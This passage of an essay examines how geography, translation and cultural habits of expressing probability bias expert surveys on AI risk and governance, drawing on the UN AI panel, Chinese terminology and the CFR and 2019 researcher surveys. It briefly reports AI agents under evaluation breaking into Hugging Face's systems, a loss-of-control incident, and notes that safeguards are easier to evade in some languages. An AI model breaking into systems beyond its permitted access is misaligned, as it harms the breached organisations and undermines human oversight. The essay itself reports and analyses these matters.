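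The Safety Report and the UN panel draw on some of the same people and institutions. Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. Balaraman Ravindran, India's nominee to the Safety Report in 2025, is also the Indian member of the UN panel, and two more UN members are senior advisers to the Safety Report. Australia chose different people, but its Safety Report representative works at CSIRO, the national science agency, according to the Australian Government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) page, and so does the Australian on the UN panel. Agreement between the two bodies is therefore weaker evidence than their combined membership would suggest.

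### What agreed text leaves out

The UN Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026, released a preliminary report in July, and has since published two shorter briefs. Its full report is due in 2027. The September brief, announced in the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), is about an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The November brief is about how countries can build up their own AI capacity. According to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, it finds that AI systems perform much worse in many under-represented languages and that their safety protections can be easier to get around in some of them.

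In the September brief, the panel warns that stopping one incident doesn't show that humans can reliably control AI agents. It doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it adds that this uncertainty isn't evidence that the systems will stay controllable. That is a sensible position for 40 people to agree on, but members could have accepted it while holding very different views of how probable a severe loss of control is. A survey that reports only a median still has the individual answers in its data, whereas nobody may have collected individual estimates for an agreed text.

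Agreement can also favour existing wording. All 40 members agreed on the preliminary report's definition of AI, which Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, traces to earlier definitions by the OECD and the European Union. He objects that the new version plays down the people who build the systems. Members from 37 countries had started from a text that mostly rich countries had written. The Safety Report has a partial remedy, since its procedures (UK government, 2024) allow the writers to record dissenting views where differences persist.

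The UN scientific panel seems to have added subjects to the risks that Western panels discuss, rather than reordered the priorities. *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (Xinhua, 2026) lists the report's seven areas, which include agriculture, culture and child safety as well as security. The report also emphasizes concentration, finding that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15% (UN News, 2026). The first brief was about loss of control, which Western panels also discuss.

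Each body's mandate explains its choice of subjects at least as well as its membership does. The General Assembly told the UN panel to cover opportunities, risks and impacts, so its list of subjects was bound to be longer than that of a report on emerging risks. The incident at Hugging Face would probably have put loss of control on any panel's agenda that summer, particularly one co-chaired by Bengio.

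Armed conflict is a strong example of this effect. It had the highest average score of all 14 harms among both African and Latin American respondents to the Pulse Check. The UN panel cannot examine it because the Assembly limited the panel's mandate to non-military uses, and the 2026 Safety Report has no section on it. Although both bodies have unusually wide membership, they say little about armed conflict, and readers could not tell from their reports that it worried these respondents most.

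Both bodies could fix part of this with little effort by asking each member for private probabilities on a few standard questions before drafting begins, then publishing the answers without names. Forty people are too few to compare regions, but the results would show how much members disagree even when they have agreed on a text. To find out whether broader panels rank risks differently, it would be better to take a list that a mostly Western panel has already rated, such as the 24 risks in the Delphi study, and put the same questions to a group with as many Africans as the Pulse Check had.

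## English questionnaires, translation and the expression of probability

Asking experts in Nairobi, Beijing and Boston the same questions is useful only if the questions mean the same thing to all of them. Language can interfere with a survey in three ways. An English invitation may discourage some experts from answering, a translated term can change what a question is about, and people who hold the same belief can express it as different percentages. Translating the questionnaire may bring in experts who ignore English emails, but it can also cause new misunderstandings.

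### What working in English costs

*The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science* (Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 908 environmental scientists of eight nationalities about working in English. All had published at least one paper in English as first author. The table shows how much more time non-native speakers needed than native speakers, among researchers with only one English paper.

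| Task in English | Countries with moderate English proficiency | Countries with low English proficiency | Does the gap close with experience? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a paper | 47% more | 91% more | Not fully |
| Writing a first draft | 51% more | 30% more | Yes |
| Preparing a talk | 94% more | 38% more | No |

The same people estimated that they would be at least as fast as native speakers if they could work in their first language, so the gap comes from working in English.

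Of these penalties, slower reading is the most likely to carry over to surveys of AI authors, because they already publish in English, as Amano's respondents did, and a questionnaire is mostly reading. A questionnaire that takes a native speaker 15 minutes would take 29 minutes with the largest reading penalty in the table, though survey questions are usually easier to read than a scientific paper. The penalty may be larger for co-authors who wrote none of the English in their papers.

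Skill in writing English matters more for a survey that asks for reasons or worries in the respondent's own words, as the English-only University College London survey did, than for one that asks only for numbers. Conference attendance matters if organisers recruit from attendee lists or through referrals. About 30% of the early-career Japanese and Spanish researchers often or always avoided English-language conferences because of the language.

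Language can also keep people off lists of published authors. Among researchers with one English paper, more than a third of non-native speakers had had a paper rejected because of its English, compared with 14% of native speakers. But language can't be keeping Chinese researchers as a whole out of the leading machine learning conferences, since 41% of NeurIPS authors now work in China.

Amano and colleagues had no Chinese respondents. AI tools have probably reduced some of the difficulties of working in English since 2023. A respondent can now save time by asking a chatbot to translate a questionnaire, but the organisers then don't know what wording the person answered.

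An English-language search for experts also misses people who publish only in other languages. The survey of environmental scientists excluded them too, so it can't show how many there are. Their absence could matter a great deal on policy questions. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) reports that academics in China staff the government's advisory bodies and often have more say in policy than their American peers. Some of these Chinese academics have little reason to write in English.

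### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean "safety" or "security". In English, "AI safety" often suggests preventing accidents or a loss of human control, while "security" suggests hackers, spies or the interests of the state. Respondents to a Chinese questionnaire about *anquan* have to decide for themselves which meaning is intended.

Professional translators don't always agree either. A Chinese draft standard for generative AI came with an English title containing the word "security". In translating it as *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) mostly used "safety" in the text itself, because its translators thought the standard was mainly about accidents and unforeseen problems. The English text of *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)*,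 from the Chinese standards committee TC260, has "safety" in its title and "security" in its first principle.

The choice affects what a reader thinks the risk is. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes standards that list 31 main risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. These standards probably include the final version of the one CSET translated. They require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. Someone who works on these questions could sincerely call *anquan* a top priority without thinking about AI escaping human control.

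In other documents, *anquan* is closer to its English meaning. In July 2024, the Communist Party's leaders called for oversight of AI *anquan* in a passage that also covered food, drugs and biological hazards. Because another part of the document dealt with AI-generated content, Sheehan concludes that the leaders had large-scale threats to public safety in mind. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes version 2.0 of the governance framework as a comprehensive account of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks. That version includes a scenario in which AI becomes self-aware and competes with humans for control.

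This evidence comes from official documents, and a machine-learning researcher who reads English papers on alignment may well understand *anquan* in the narrower sense. Organisers could find out by asking respondents which harms they had in mind.

### Defining the catastrophe

American and Chinese security experts have tried to clarify such terms together. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) hold an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security. According to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), the two sides proposed 20 AI risk terms at a meeting in Munich in February 2025 and exchanged definitions of nine.

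Keeping a survey in English does not prevent respondents from misunderstanding its terms, because English-language sources define "existential risk" differently. The *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) from Brookings, an American think tank, includes any event that permanently harms at least 20% of the world's population or makes half of the world's infrastructure unusable, even temporarily. AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, under which the event must wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. A solar storm that shut down half the world's infrastructure for a month would meet Brookings' definition but not Bostrom's.

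"Loss of control" has a similar problem. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) states that Chinese literature has no established definition of the term as applied to AI. It proposes one close to the American version, in which a system stops following human objectives or people can no longer oversee it effectively. But it also lists loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which terrorists could obtain from an AI model. English-language surveys usually count that as malicious use. A respondent using the broader meaning could give "loss of control" a higher probability without being any more worried that AI systems will stop following human objectives.

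The English translation of 通用人工智能, the Chinese term for artificial general intelligence (AGI), is disputed. After the Politburo, a group of China's most senior leaders, promoted its development in April 2023, Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* noted that translators also render the term as "general artificial intelligence" and "general-purpose artificial intelligence". A state-run newspaper defined it as AI with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability", which doesn't require AI to match humans at any task.

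William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, both of CSET, think people make too much of the difference between the Chinese and English terms for AGI. They told Kuo in *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence Myths and Misinformation* that their team had studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and found the terms used interchangeably, often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. Yet CSET chose "general purpose artificial intelligence" when it translated Yuan's *Song-Chun Zhu* (2025), an article about a prominent Chinese AI scientist. Commenters on the 2026 post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan* were still arguing over the phrase.

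Hannas and Chang are probably right about how Chinese researchers use "AGI", but the term is still unsafe to use in a survey because it has no fixed meaning in English either. Someone who takes it to mean "general-purpose AI" could reasonably answer that it has already arrived. The AI Impacts surveys largely avoid this problem by defining high-level machine intelligence in terms of what machines can do and at what cost.

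### Checking a translation

Back-translation is a common check. One translator puts the questionnaire into Chinese, another who hasn't seen the original translates it back into English, and the organisers compare the two English versions. This is good at catching slips such as one in the second Tsinghua glossary, whose English half warns of what terrorists could learn from AI "without insufficient management". That reverses the Chinese meaning, and a back-translation into Chinese would expose the mistake.

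Back-translation can miss ambiguity. If "AI safety" is translated as *anquan* and then back as "AI safety", the two English versions match even if Chinese respondents are thinking about censorship. Back-translation can also reveal a change in wording without showing whether it matters. Corvino and Li's survey of Beijing students used the Chinese for "frontier AI" in place of "transformative AI" because the phrase was more familiar. The change could matter, since frontier AI already exists and transformative AI may not.

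In a cognitive interview, a researcher asks someone from the target group to think aloud while answering, or to explain each question in their own words. Ten interviews with engineers in Hangzhou might quickly reveal whether *anquan* makes them think of political content or runaway systems. But ten interviews are too few to show how common each reading is or how far it moves the median answer. The engineers may also withhold politically awkward interpretations, particularly if the interviewer is recording.

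A description of the event, such as "every human being dies as a result of AI", is much harder to misread in any language than a name such as "existential risk". Translators of "permanent and severe disempowerment" would still have to decide carefully who loses power and over what.

### Overconfidence and other habits

Even with a perfect translation, two people can hold the same belief and give different probabilities. *Probability Judgment Accuracy* (Yates, Zhu and colleagues, 1989) describes one of the early cross-cultural experiments on this. Chinese and American participants answered general-knowledge questions, such as whether potatoes grow better in warm or cool climates, and said how certain they were of each answer. Japanese participants did a similar task in a second study. On such a task, someone who is 80% sure on average but gets only 65% of the answers right is overconfident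 by 15 percentage points.

*Cultural Differences in Answerability Judgments*, a study with Asian and Swedish samples, summarises earlier research on overconfidence. People in China and India generally showed more overconfidence than Americans, while people in Japan did not. The difference also appeared after researchers accounted for how many questions each group got right. If this applies to AI researchers, a single "Asian" group in a survey combines people who differ considerably in overconfidence.

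Overconfidence would also poorly explain why people trained in Asia gave a higher median on the AI Impacts extinction question. On a question with two possible answers, overconfidence pushes probabilities away from 50%. An overconfident respondent who thinks extinction is unlikely would give 1% instead of 5%. Overconfidence among Chinese-trained and Indian-trained respondents should therefore have lowered the Asian median.

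More recent experiments weaken any general claim about Asian overconfidence. Moore, Dev and Goncharova (2018), in *Cultural Differences in Overconfidence*, compared individualistic and collectivistic cultures on three measures. They found no systematic difference in how far people overestimated their own performance or their rank among others, but people in collectivistic cultures were more overprecise, meaning too sure that their answers were correct. In a timeline survey, an overprecise respondent might put the 10% and 90% dates too close together, which need not change the 50% date.

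*Overconfidence is universal?*, also from 2018, reports experiments with Japanese, Hong Kong Chinese, European Canadian and East Asian Canadian participants. The researchers varied the subject, the incentives and how much participants knew about the task. People were overconfident, underconfident or accurate depending on the context, and the groups differed in how strongly they reacted to incentives. Paying the members of an expert panel may therefore change how well their confidence matches their accuracy, and the effect may differ by country.

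The reasons countries differ are even less clear. In *Culture and Probability Judgment Accuracy*, Lechuga and Wiebe (2011) observe that researchers had seldom tried to explain the variation. In their review, Weber and Morris (2009) find little support for the idea that lasting cultural traits account for national differences in judgment, and they point to evidence that the same person's biases can change with the situation.

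People given the same information may also answer conditional questions differently. In *Understanding Conditionals in the East*, Chinese and Japanese participants judged how likely an "if … then" statement was to be true and how likely it was to be false, and their answers were compared with earlier French ones. There were seven equally likely cases. Four met the "if" part, and three of those four also met the "then" part, so the conditional probability is 3/4. This was the answer of 69% of French, 62% of Japanese and 51% of Chinese participants. Another 14% of Japanese and 7% of Chinese participants, but no French ones, gave 3/7 for true and 1/7 for false, which don't add up to 1.

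AI surveys also ask conditional questions, such as how likely a catastrophe is if progress is rapid. A respondent who gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and a catastrophe a 10% chance if progress is rapid, should answer 10%, but will answer 2.3% if they mistakenly report the chance of both. In the experiment, though, the equivalent mistake (3/7 for true and 4/7 for false) was more common among the French (14%) than among the Chinese (7%) or Japanese (8%). AI researchers also use conditional probability in their work, so they probably make this mistake less often than most people.

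Psychologists have often found that East Asian students choose the middle of a rating scale more often, and the ends less often, than American students do. On a scale from 1 to 5, this can make one group look less worried when it is only less emphatic. On a scale from 0% to 100%, a tendency to answer near the middle would raise low estimates of extinction risk and lower estimates for events that respondents consider almost certain. A survey can detect this tendency by including a few such events.

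### Judging risks in a foreign language

Answering in English might change people's judgments as well as the effort they make. In an experiment by Keysar and colleagues, participants chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. People tend to prefer the certain option when the outcomes are described as lives saved, but less so when the same outcomes are described as lives lost. According to *The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions* (2026), this wording had less influence on participants who answered in a foreign language.

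One explanation for why people may decide differently in a foreign language was that it provokes less emotion. *Why Should We Study the Foreign Language Effect*, a 2023 review, reports that changes in emotional arousal mostly did not predict changes in people's decisions. It favours the idea that people monitor their own thinking differently in a foreign language.

The foreign language effect may not extend to probability estimates. *The limits of the foreign language effect on decision-making* (Vives, Aparici and Costa, 2018) reports six studies of two other biases, judging a decision by how it turned out and judging how likely something is by how typical it seems. The studies found no sign that using a foreign language changed either bias. Judging how likely something is resembles forecasting more than choosing between medical programmes does, so these results are a reason to expect little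 effect on timelines. A small effect on extinction estimates would be less surprising, because extinction is a more emotional subject.

*Some linguistic and pragmatic considerations affecting science reporting in English* (Kourilova-Urbanczik, 2012) lists modality, the use of words such as "may" and "must" to express degrees of certainty, among the main problems for non-native writers. Someone who writes that AI "will" destroy jobs may be less certain than the word suggests. Percentages avoid this problem, but people round them in different ways.

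### The same belief, two medians

Suppose two groups of 100 experts hold the same beliefs about extinction. In each group, 30 people privately think the chance is 2%, 40 think it is 7% and 30 think it is 20%. Members of group A round their answers to the nearest 5%. Members of group B round theirs to the nearest 10%, and they never answer 0%, because they feel it would mean extinction is impossible.

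| Private belief | People in each group | Answer in group A | Answer in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30 | 0% | 10% |
| 7% | 40 | 5% | 10% |
| 20% | 30 | 20% | 20% |
| **Median: 7%** | | **5%** | **10%** |
| **Mean: 9.4%** | | **8%** | **13%** |

Rounding alone would produce published medians of 5% and 10%, the same as in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, even though nobody disagrees. Group B's refusal to answer 0% doesn't affect its median, but it raises the mean from 10% to 13%, so reporting means would not remove the problem.

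The individual answers would give some clues about whether the groups really disagree. Nobody in group B says 5%, and the same share of each group says 20%. If the groups really disagreed, more people in group B would probably give high answers too. Researchers may be able to check whether low answers are missing, without more high ones, among the anonymised answers of AI Impacts' Asian-trained respondents. This pattern would only be suggestive, because a real difference confined to low probabilities could look much the same.

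### An experiment with bilingual experts

A better test would randomly assign bilingual experts to a questionnaire in Chinese or English. The organisers should assign the language only after people agree to take part, so that it can't affect who joins. Any difference between the two groups beyond chance would then come from the language of the questions, not from who answered them.

The study would need about 330 people per language for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in means, if answers varied as much as on the AI Impacts extinction question (a standard deviation of 23 points). If each person answered in both languages a few weeks apart, about 100 people might be enough, assuming a correlation of 0.7 between their two answers. However, some would remember their first answers, which would hide part of the effect.

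Random assignment would not detect a habit that people carry from one language to the other. If group B's members round to the nearest 10% in both Chinese and English, the group's two halves will match and still differ from group A. Instead of asking for percentages, the organisers could ask whether extinction is more or less likely than drawing a red ball from an urn with 3 red balls among 100, then repeat the question with 10 and 25. Groups A and B would give identical answers to all three questions, unlike two groups that really disagreed.

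A separate experiment could measure how language affects who responds. The organisers would send the invitation and questionnaire in Chinese to a random half of a list of authors in China, and in English to the rest. If 4.3% answered in English, as in the University College London survey, about 2,600 invitations in each language would usually be enough to detect a rise to 6%. That survey sent almost 100,000 invitations, so the main cost would be translation.

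A difference between answers in the two languages could still have causes other than translation. A questionnaire in Chinese may make respondents think of Chinese readers, including officials, and answer more cautiously. The organisers could check for this by including both politically sensitive and non-sensitive questions about AI. If the answers differ only on the sensitive questions, caution is a more likely cause than translation.

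## Answers on governance and on competition between countries

Geographic bias could be larger on questions about governance and competition between countries than on technical ones. Forecasting whether the United States and China will sign an AI treaty requires a view of both governments, and most forecasters live under only one of them. They know its institutions better and may want it to come out ahead. A technical question, such as when a robot will fold laundry, requires no such view, and people in different regions can look at the same evidence.

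Predictions about rivalry can also affect whether it occurs. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that China does not appear to be racing towards superintelligence now, but may feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold. If American experts wrongly forecast a race and Washington acts on the forecast, they could help cause one.

Surveys on this subject often mix forecasts with value judgments. Later events can show whether a respondent in Shanghai was right that states *will* cooperate, but not whether the respondent was right that they *should*. Answers to the two kinds of question can also differ. In a June 2026 poll of American adults, Pew Research Center (2026) found that three times as many thought China was ahead in AI as thought the United States was, while 43% considered American leadership extremely or very important.

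### Whom researchers trusted in 2019

The most detailed regional evidence dates from autumn 2019, when Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences, 17% of the 3,030 they emailed. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports the regional results, and *Forecasting AI Progress* reports the timelines from the same survey. Each respondent rated how much they trusted five organisations, drawn at random from a longer list, to shape advanced AI "in the best interests of the public". The scale ran from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal).

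International and scientific bodies scored highest, and national militaries and Chinese technology companies scored low. The table gives the averages for selected organisations, with separate columns for people who took their first degree in the United States or China. The last column is a recalculation, explained below.

| Organisation | All respondents | US-trained | China-trained | If 57% were China-trained |
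|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-governmental scientific organisations | 2.12 | 1.92 | 2.21 | 2.17 |
| Intergovernmental research bodies (like CERN) | 2.08 | 2.13 | 2.09 | 2.09 |
| European Union | 1.98 | 1.64 | 2.06 | 2.02 |
| United Nations | 1.74 | 1.73 | 1.85 | 1.79 |
| Microsoft | 1.43 | 1.38 | 1.90 | 1.67 |
| US government | 0.94 | 1.08 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Tencent | 0.69 | 0.54 | 1.59 | 1.14 |
| US military | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
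| Baidu | 0.50 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Chinese government | 0.38 | 0.14 | 1.30 | 0.85 |
| Chinese military | 0.38 | 0.27 | 1.01 | 0.65 |

The widest gap is over the Chinese government, which China-trained respondents rated 1.16 points higher than US-trained ones did. The groups had only 14 and 27 respondents, but based on the standard errors, the true gap is probably between 0.8 and 1.5 points. Their ratings of the US government hardly differed.

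National loyalty explains this only in part. US-trained respondents rated the US government 0.94 points above the Chinese government. China-trained respondents rated the Chinese government just 0.30 points above the US government, a difference that could be due to chance, and they trusted Western technology companies more than Chinese ones (1.56 against 1.29). Respondents trained in Europe rated the European Union lower than those trained in Asia did (1.96 against 2.15).

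China-trained respondents also gave higher trust ratings in general. In a regression that controlled for the organisation being rated and the respondent's gender, workplace type and place of work, US-trained respondents gave ratings about 0.36 points lower than China-trained ones. That could reflect real trust or a habit of choosing higher numbers. Place of work made no detectable difference, but the survey reached too few people in China to test this well. Only people doing research in the United States or China could rate the two countries' militaries, and 116 of those 126 ratings came from people in the United States.

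The "China-trained" column therefore describes mostly people like Lin, the hypothetical researcher in California. Of the 31 ratings that China-trained respondents gave the two militaries, at least 21 came from people working in the United States. Researchers who stayed in China may trust their government more than those who left, and they may also feel less free to criticise it. Both would widen the gap in a survey conducted in China.

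### What a different mix does to the ranking

China-trained respondents supplied about 15% of the trust ratings in 2019. In the Carnegie Endowment's count of NeurIPS 2025 authors, 57% had first degrees from China. The last column of the table shows what the averages would have been if China-trained respondents had supplied 57% of the ratings and each group had answered as it did in 2019.

The five most trusted organisations keep their order. The fourth, not in the table, is the Partnership on AI, a consortium of companies, academics and civil society groups. Lower down, Tencent rises from 15th of 21 to 12th, above the US government, and the US military drops to last place, just below the Chinese military. The Chinese government's score more than doubles and nearly reaches that of the US government. The finding that researchers trust scientific and international bodies therefore holds under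 a very different regional mix, but their distrust of Chinese organisations depends heavily on who answered. The exact ranks near the bottom are unreliable because most of the averages for China-trained respondents come from fewer than 20 people.

Changing the panel's geographic mix would change what some answers are about, as well as the opinions they express. Respondents rated "the government of" the country where they do research, so the overall average of 1.33 combines ratings of many governments. People trained in Europe gave theirs 1.64, and people trained in North America gave theirs 1.17. More respondents in Beijing would add ratings of the Chinese government, which few in the sample were rating in answer to this question. It is also unclear from the question which public's interests are meant.

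Zhang and colleagues also asked respondents to rate the importance of managing 13 issues over the next ten years, again from 0 to 3. Reducing the risks of US–China competition came last, at 1.77, whereas the American public gave it 2.52 in a 2018 poll. China-trained respondents gave it 2.26, US-trained ones 1.90 and European-trained ones 1.59. The average for Asia was 1.84, but 17 of the 47 people in that group trained in China, so the other 30 must have averaged about 1.6, the same as the Europeans. Respondents trained in the US and China seem to have taken the rivalry more seriously than everyone else, although the groups are small.

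Surveillance divided respondents more sharply. It ranked first among those trained in Europe (2.81) and last among those trained in China (2.10). But when Corvino and Li asked Beijing students about AI's risks in 2024, surveillance and loss of privacy received the most first-choice votes, so the low score doesn't settle what people in China think.

Some policy questions show no such split. Of all respondents, 68% wanted AI safety research to have higher priority, and region of training made no detectable difference once the analysis controlled for gender and workplace. Other characteristics also sometimes matter more than nationality. Researchers working in the United States gave the US military a score of 0.73, while the American public gave it 1.56. This gap is more than twice the one between US-trained and China-trained researchers.

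### A mostly American panel on the world in 2035

In its questionnaire *AI and the Next Global Order*, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asked foreign-policy experts how AI will affect the balance of power. CFR asked almost entirely for forecasts, such as how likely it is that a binding treaty on frontier AI, with verification comparable to international nuclear inspections, will be in force by 2035. It also asked who would have driven such a treaty, whether AI is making US–China relations more or less stable, and whether the two countries will share the frontier or one will fall far behind.

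*How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* (Brandt and Segal) reports the results of a survey that CFR emailed to its own members and to the Council of Councils, a network of foreign-policy institutes around the world. CFR received 362 responses between April and June 2026, but only 237 people answered every section. More than 80% expected international AI governance to be closer to fragmented than to coherent. Respondents split almost evenly on whether two or three actors (46%) or dozens (54%) would be able to build frontier systems. The most common answer on a binding agreement was that a deal between Washington and Beijing would drive it.

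About 230 respondents said where they were based, and 84% of them chose North America. Roughly 12 were in Europe and seven in East Asia and the Pacific, a category that also covers Japan and Australia, so it is possible that nobody answered from China. The form had no questions about nationality, place of training or working language.

The gap is even wider for questions about poorer countries. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that 64% thought the Global South would benefit meaningfully only if developers moved to kinds of AI that use fewer resources. At most eight respondents were based in sub-Saharan Africa, the Middle East and North Africa, South and Southeast Asia, and Latin America combined. The panel may include experts who know those regions well, but it has almost none of the local knowledge that the UN's survey on benefits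 sought.

According to the form, the profile questions would allow comparisons by region. Seven people are too few for such a comparison, and Brandt and Segal compare only age groups. Their comparison suggests that a panel's make-up affects its answers on this topic. Among respondents aged 35 to 49, 61% expected frontier AI to stay concentrated, compared with 32% of those aged 65 or over. The older group made up 41% of those who gave their age, so the near-even overall split partly reflects how many older people CFR reached.

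Nobody will be able to score these forecasts precisely in 2035. Respondents rated the treaty from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and they may have meant different probabilities by the same word. The median score for coherence was 29 out of 100, but CFR did not describe a world that would score 29. The Forecasting Research Institute defined its question about government restrictions on AI more carefully. The median expert on its panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. Days after the survey closed in June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This didn't count, because Anthropic had already released them. A rule this strict lets anyone compare the accuracy of American and Chinese forecasters.

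Other panels on security and world order also lean American. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* draws on former under secretaries, retired US generals and former National Security Council staff, though its title doesn't mention a country. The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* surveyed a broader group of 447 respondents from 72 countries, but about half were US citizens.

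Most of the Atlantic Council's respondents expected China to overtake the United States economically by 2036, according to Semafor's *China set to supplant US in next decade, analysts predict* (2026). This does not look like simple national favouritism, but the respondents could still be biased. People who work on national security may overrate a rival because watching for threats is their job.

### Samples and conversations

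No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked Chinese and American experts the same questions about an AI race, cooperation, export controls or a pause. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (July 2026) recommended a survey in both countries on AI's risks and the best ways to address them. It predicts contradictory answers with no clear majority, but says the survey might also find unexpected agreement across borders. The closest existing comparison of views on a pause is between Beijing students and ordinary American adults, two groups that differ in much more than nationality.

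Most of what foreigners know about Chinese experts' views on these subjects comes from conversations. The dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University's CISS, which produced the glossary of AI terms described earlier, has had twelve rounds, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. Its delegations total nearly 40 experts, and two private foundations fund it. Such meetings can show which proposals serious people on both sides are willing to discuss, but not how many of their colleagues agree, because the organisers choose participants who are senior and willing to talk to the other side. People who have met for years may also have moved towards each other's views.

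Participants can have an interest in what their listeners conclude, particularly about export controls. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* draws on conversations with Chinese experts in Tokyo and concludes that American restrictions seem to be followed by Chinese progress in AI, as in other technologies. The experts may be right, but they would have reason to say so even if the restrictions were working, since they presumably want Washington to drop them. American officials who designed the controls have the opposite incentive. Asking experts in both countries to forecast how far Chinese models will trail American ones in 2028, with and without the controls, would at least put both sides' predictions on record.

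Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements by technical and policy leaders in the two countries. Some leaders in each country expressed concern about artificial general intelligence, intelligence explosions (AI rapidly improving itself) and systems that escape human control. Like the speeches of China's famous scientists, these statements show that the concern exists but not how common it is.

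*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, provides second-hand evidence about China. Participants who knew Chinese research circles described widespread scepticism there about intelligence explosions, and one said that Chinese companies "just want to use AI to make some money". The study calls its international comparisons speculative, and two findings give reason for caution. European participants reported similar scepticism at home, so Silicon Valley may be the exception. In the AI Impacts surveys, people trained in Asia gave earlier dates for HLMI than others did, although someone can expect HLMI soon without expecting an intelligence explosion.

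### Do forecasters favour their own side?

People tend to think that the outcomes they want are more likely. *Hope and Fear in Times of Crisis* reports a study of 1,029 Israelis during the war that followed the October 7th attacks. On average, they gave higher probabilities to outcomes they preferred and lower ones to outcomes they feared, and optimists did so more strongly. These were ordinary citizens living through a war, so experts answering a questionnaire about AI in calmer conditions would probably show this tendency less.

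*People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments* reports that people show more of this bias when they have to name a winner than when they estimate how likely each outcome is. CFR's question about the frontier in 2035 carried the greater risk of bias because respondents had to pick one description from a list that included American dominance and Chinese dominance. Asking for a probability for each description would have reduced the influence of national hopes and produced answers that someone could score.

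*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* found that, in a three-year forecasting tournament, thousands of people predicted hundreds of geopolitical events with confidence that roughly matched their accuracy. This is encouraging, because forecasters who let their hopes inflate every probability could not have been so well calibrated. But the organisers had designed the questions and the way people worked together to improve accuracy, which one-off expert surveys rarely do. A group can also be well calibrated overall and still be too hopeful on the few questions that involve its own country.

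People can also misread a rival without being loyal to their own side. In mirror imaging, they assume that the other side reasons as they would. *Blinded By Bias* (2025), a report by the Dutch research institute HCSS, lists this among the biases of Western policymakers before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. War looked irrational to them, so they assumed it looked irrational in Moscow. The report leaves the size of this effect to later research. The effect is hard to separate from ordinary ignorance. Analysts could correctly foresee that an invasion would badly hurt Russia and still misjudge how much risk its leaders would accept.

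None of this puts a number on national bias in forecasts about AI. A panel with members in both countries could calculate one:

own-side bias = (average forecast − share that happened, for events good for the forecaster's country) − (the same difference, for events good for the rival)

Suppose American panelists give an average probability of 60% to 20 events that would favour the United States, and 10 of them (50%) happen. They give an average of 30% to 20 events that would favour China, and 8 (40%) happen. Their forecasts are 10 points too high for the first group and 10 points too low for the second, so their own-side bias, the difference between the two errors, is 20 points. Taking the difference removes the effect of any general habit of giving high or low probabilities. Luck could easily produce a 20-point gap with so few events, so the panel would need about a hundred of each kind.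 It would also need to decide in advance which country each event favours, which is not always obvious because some events, such as an AI treaty, might be good for both.

The calculation can't be done for value judgments because there is no outcome to subtract. If 80% of American experts and 40% of Chinese experts thought their governments should accept a pause, we couldn't call either group biased. The only error would be to publish one group's answer as everyone's.

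### Can China specialists stand in for Chinese experts?

Organisers who can't recruit in China could invite foreigners who study it. Specialists such as Singer and colleagues may well understand Beijing's AI policy better than a computer-vision researcher in Hangzhou does, and they can speak freely.

Specialist knowledge appears to help with some forecasts and not others. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) examines forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. AI governance is closer to the nuclear question, since both depend on how governments handle a dangerous technology. But in the political psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of 284 experts, people were often less accurate inside their own field than outside it. Nobody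 has yet tested whether specialist knowledge improves forecasts about AI treaties.

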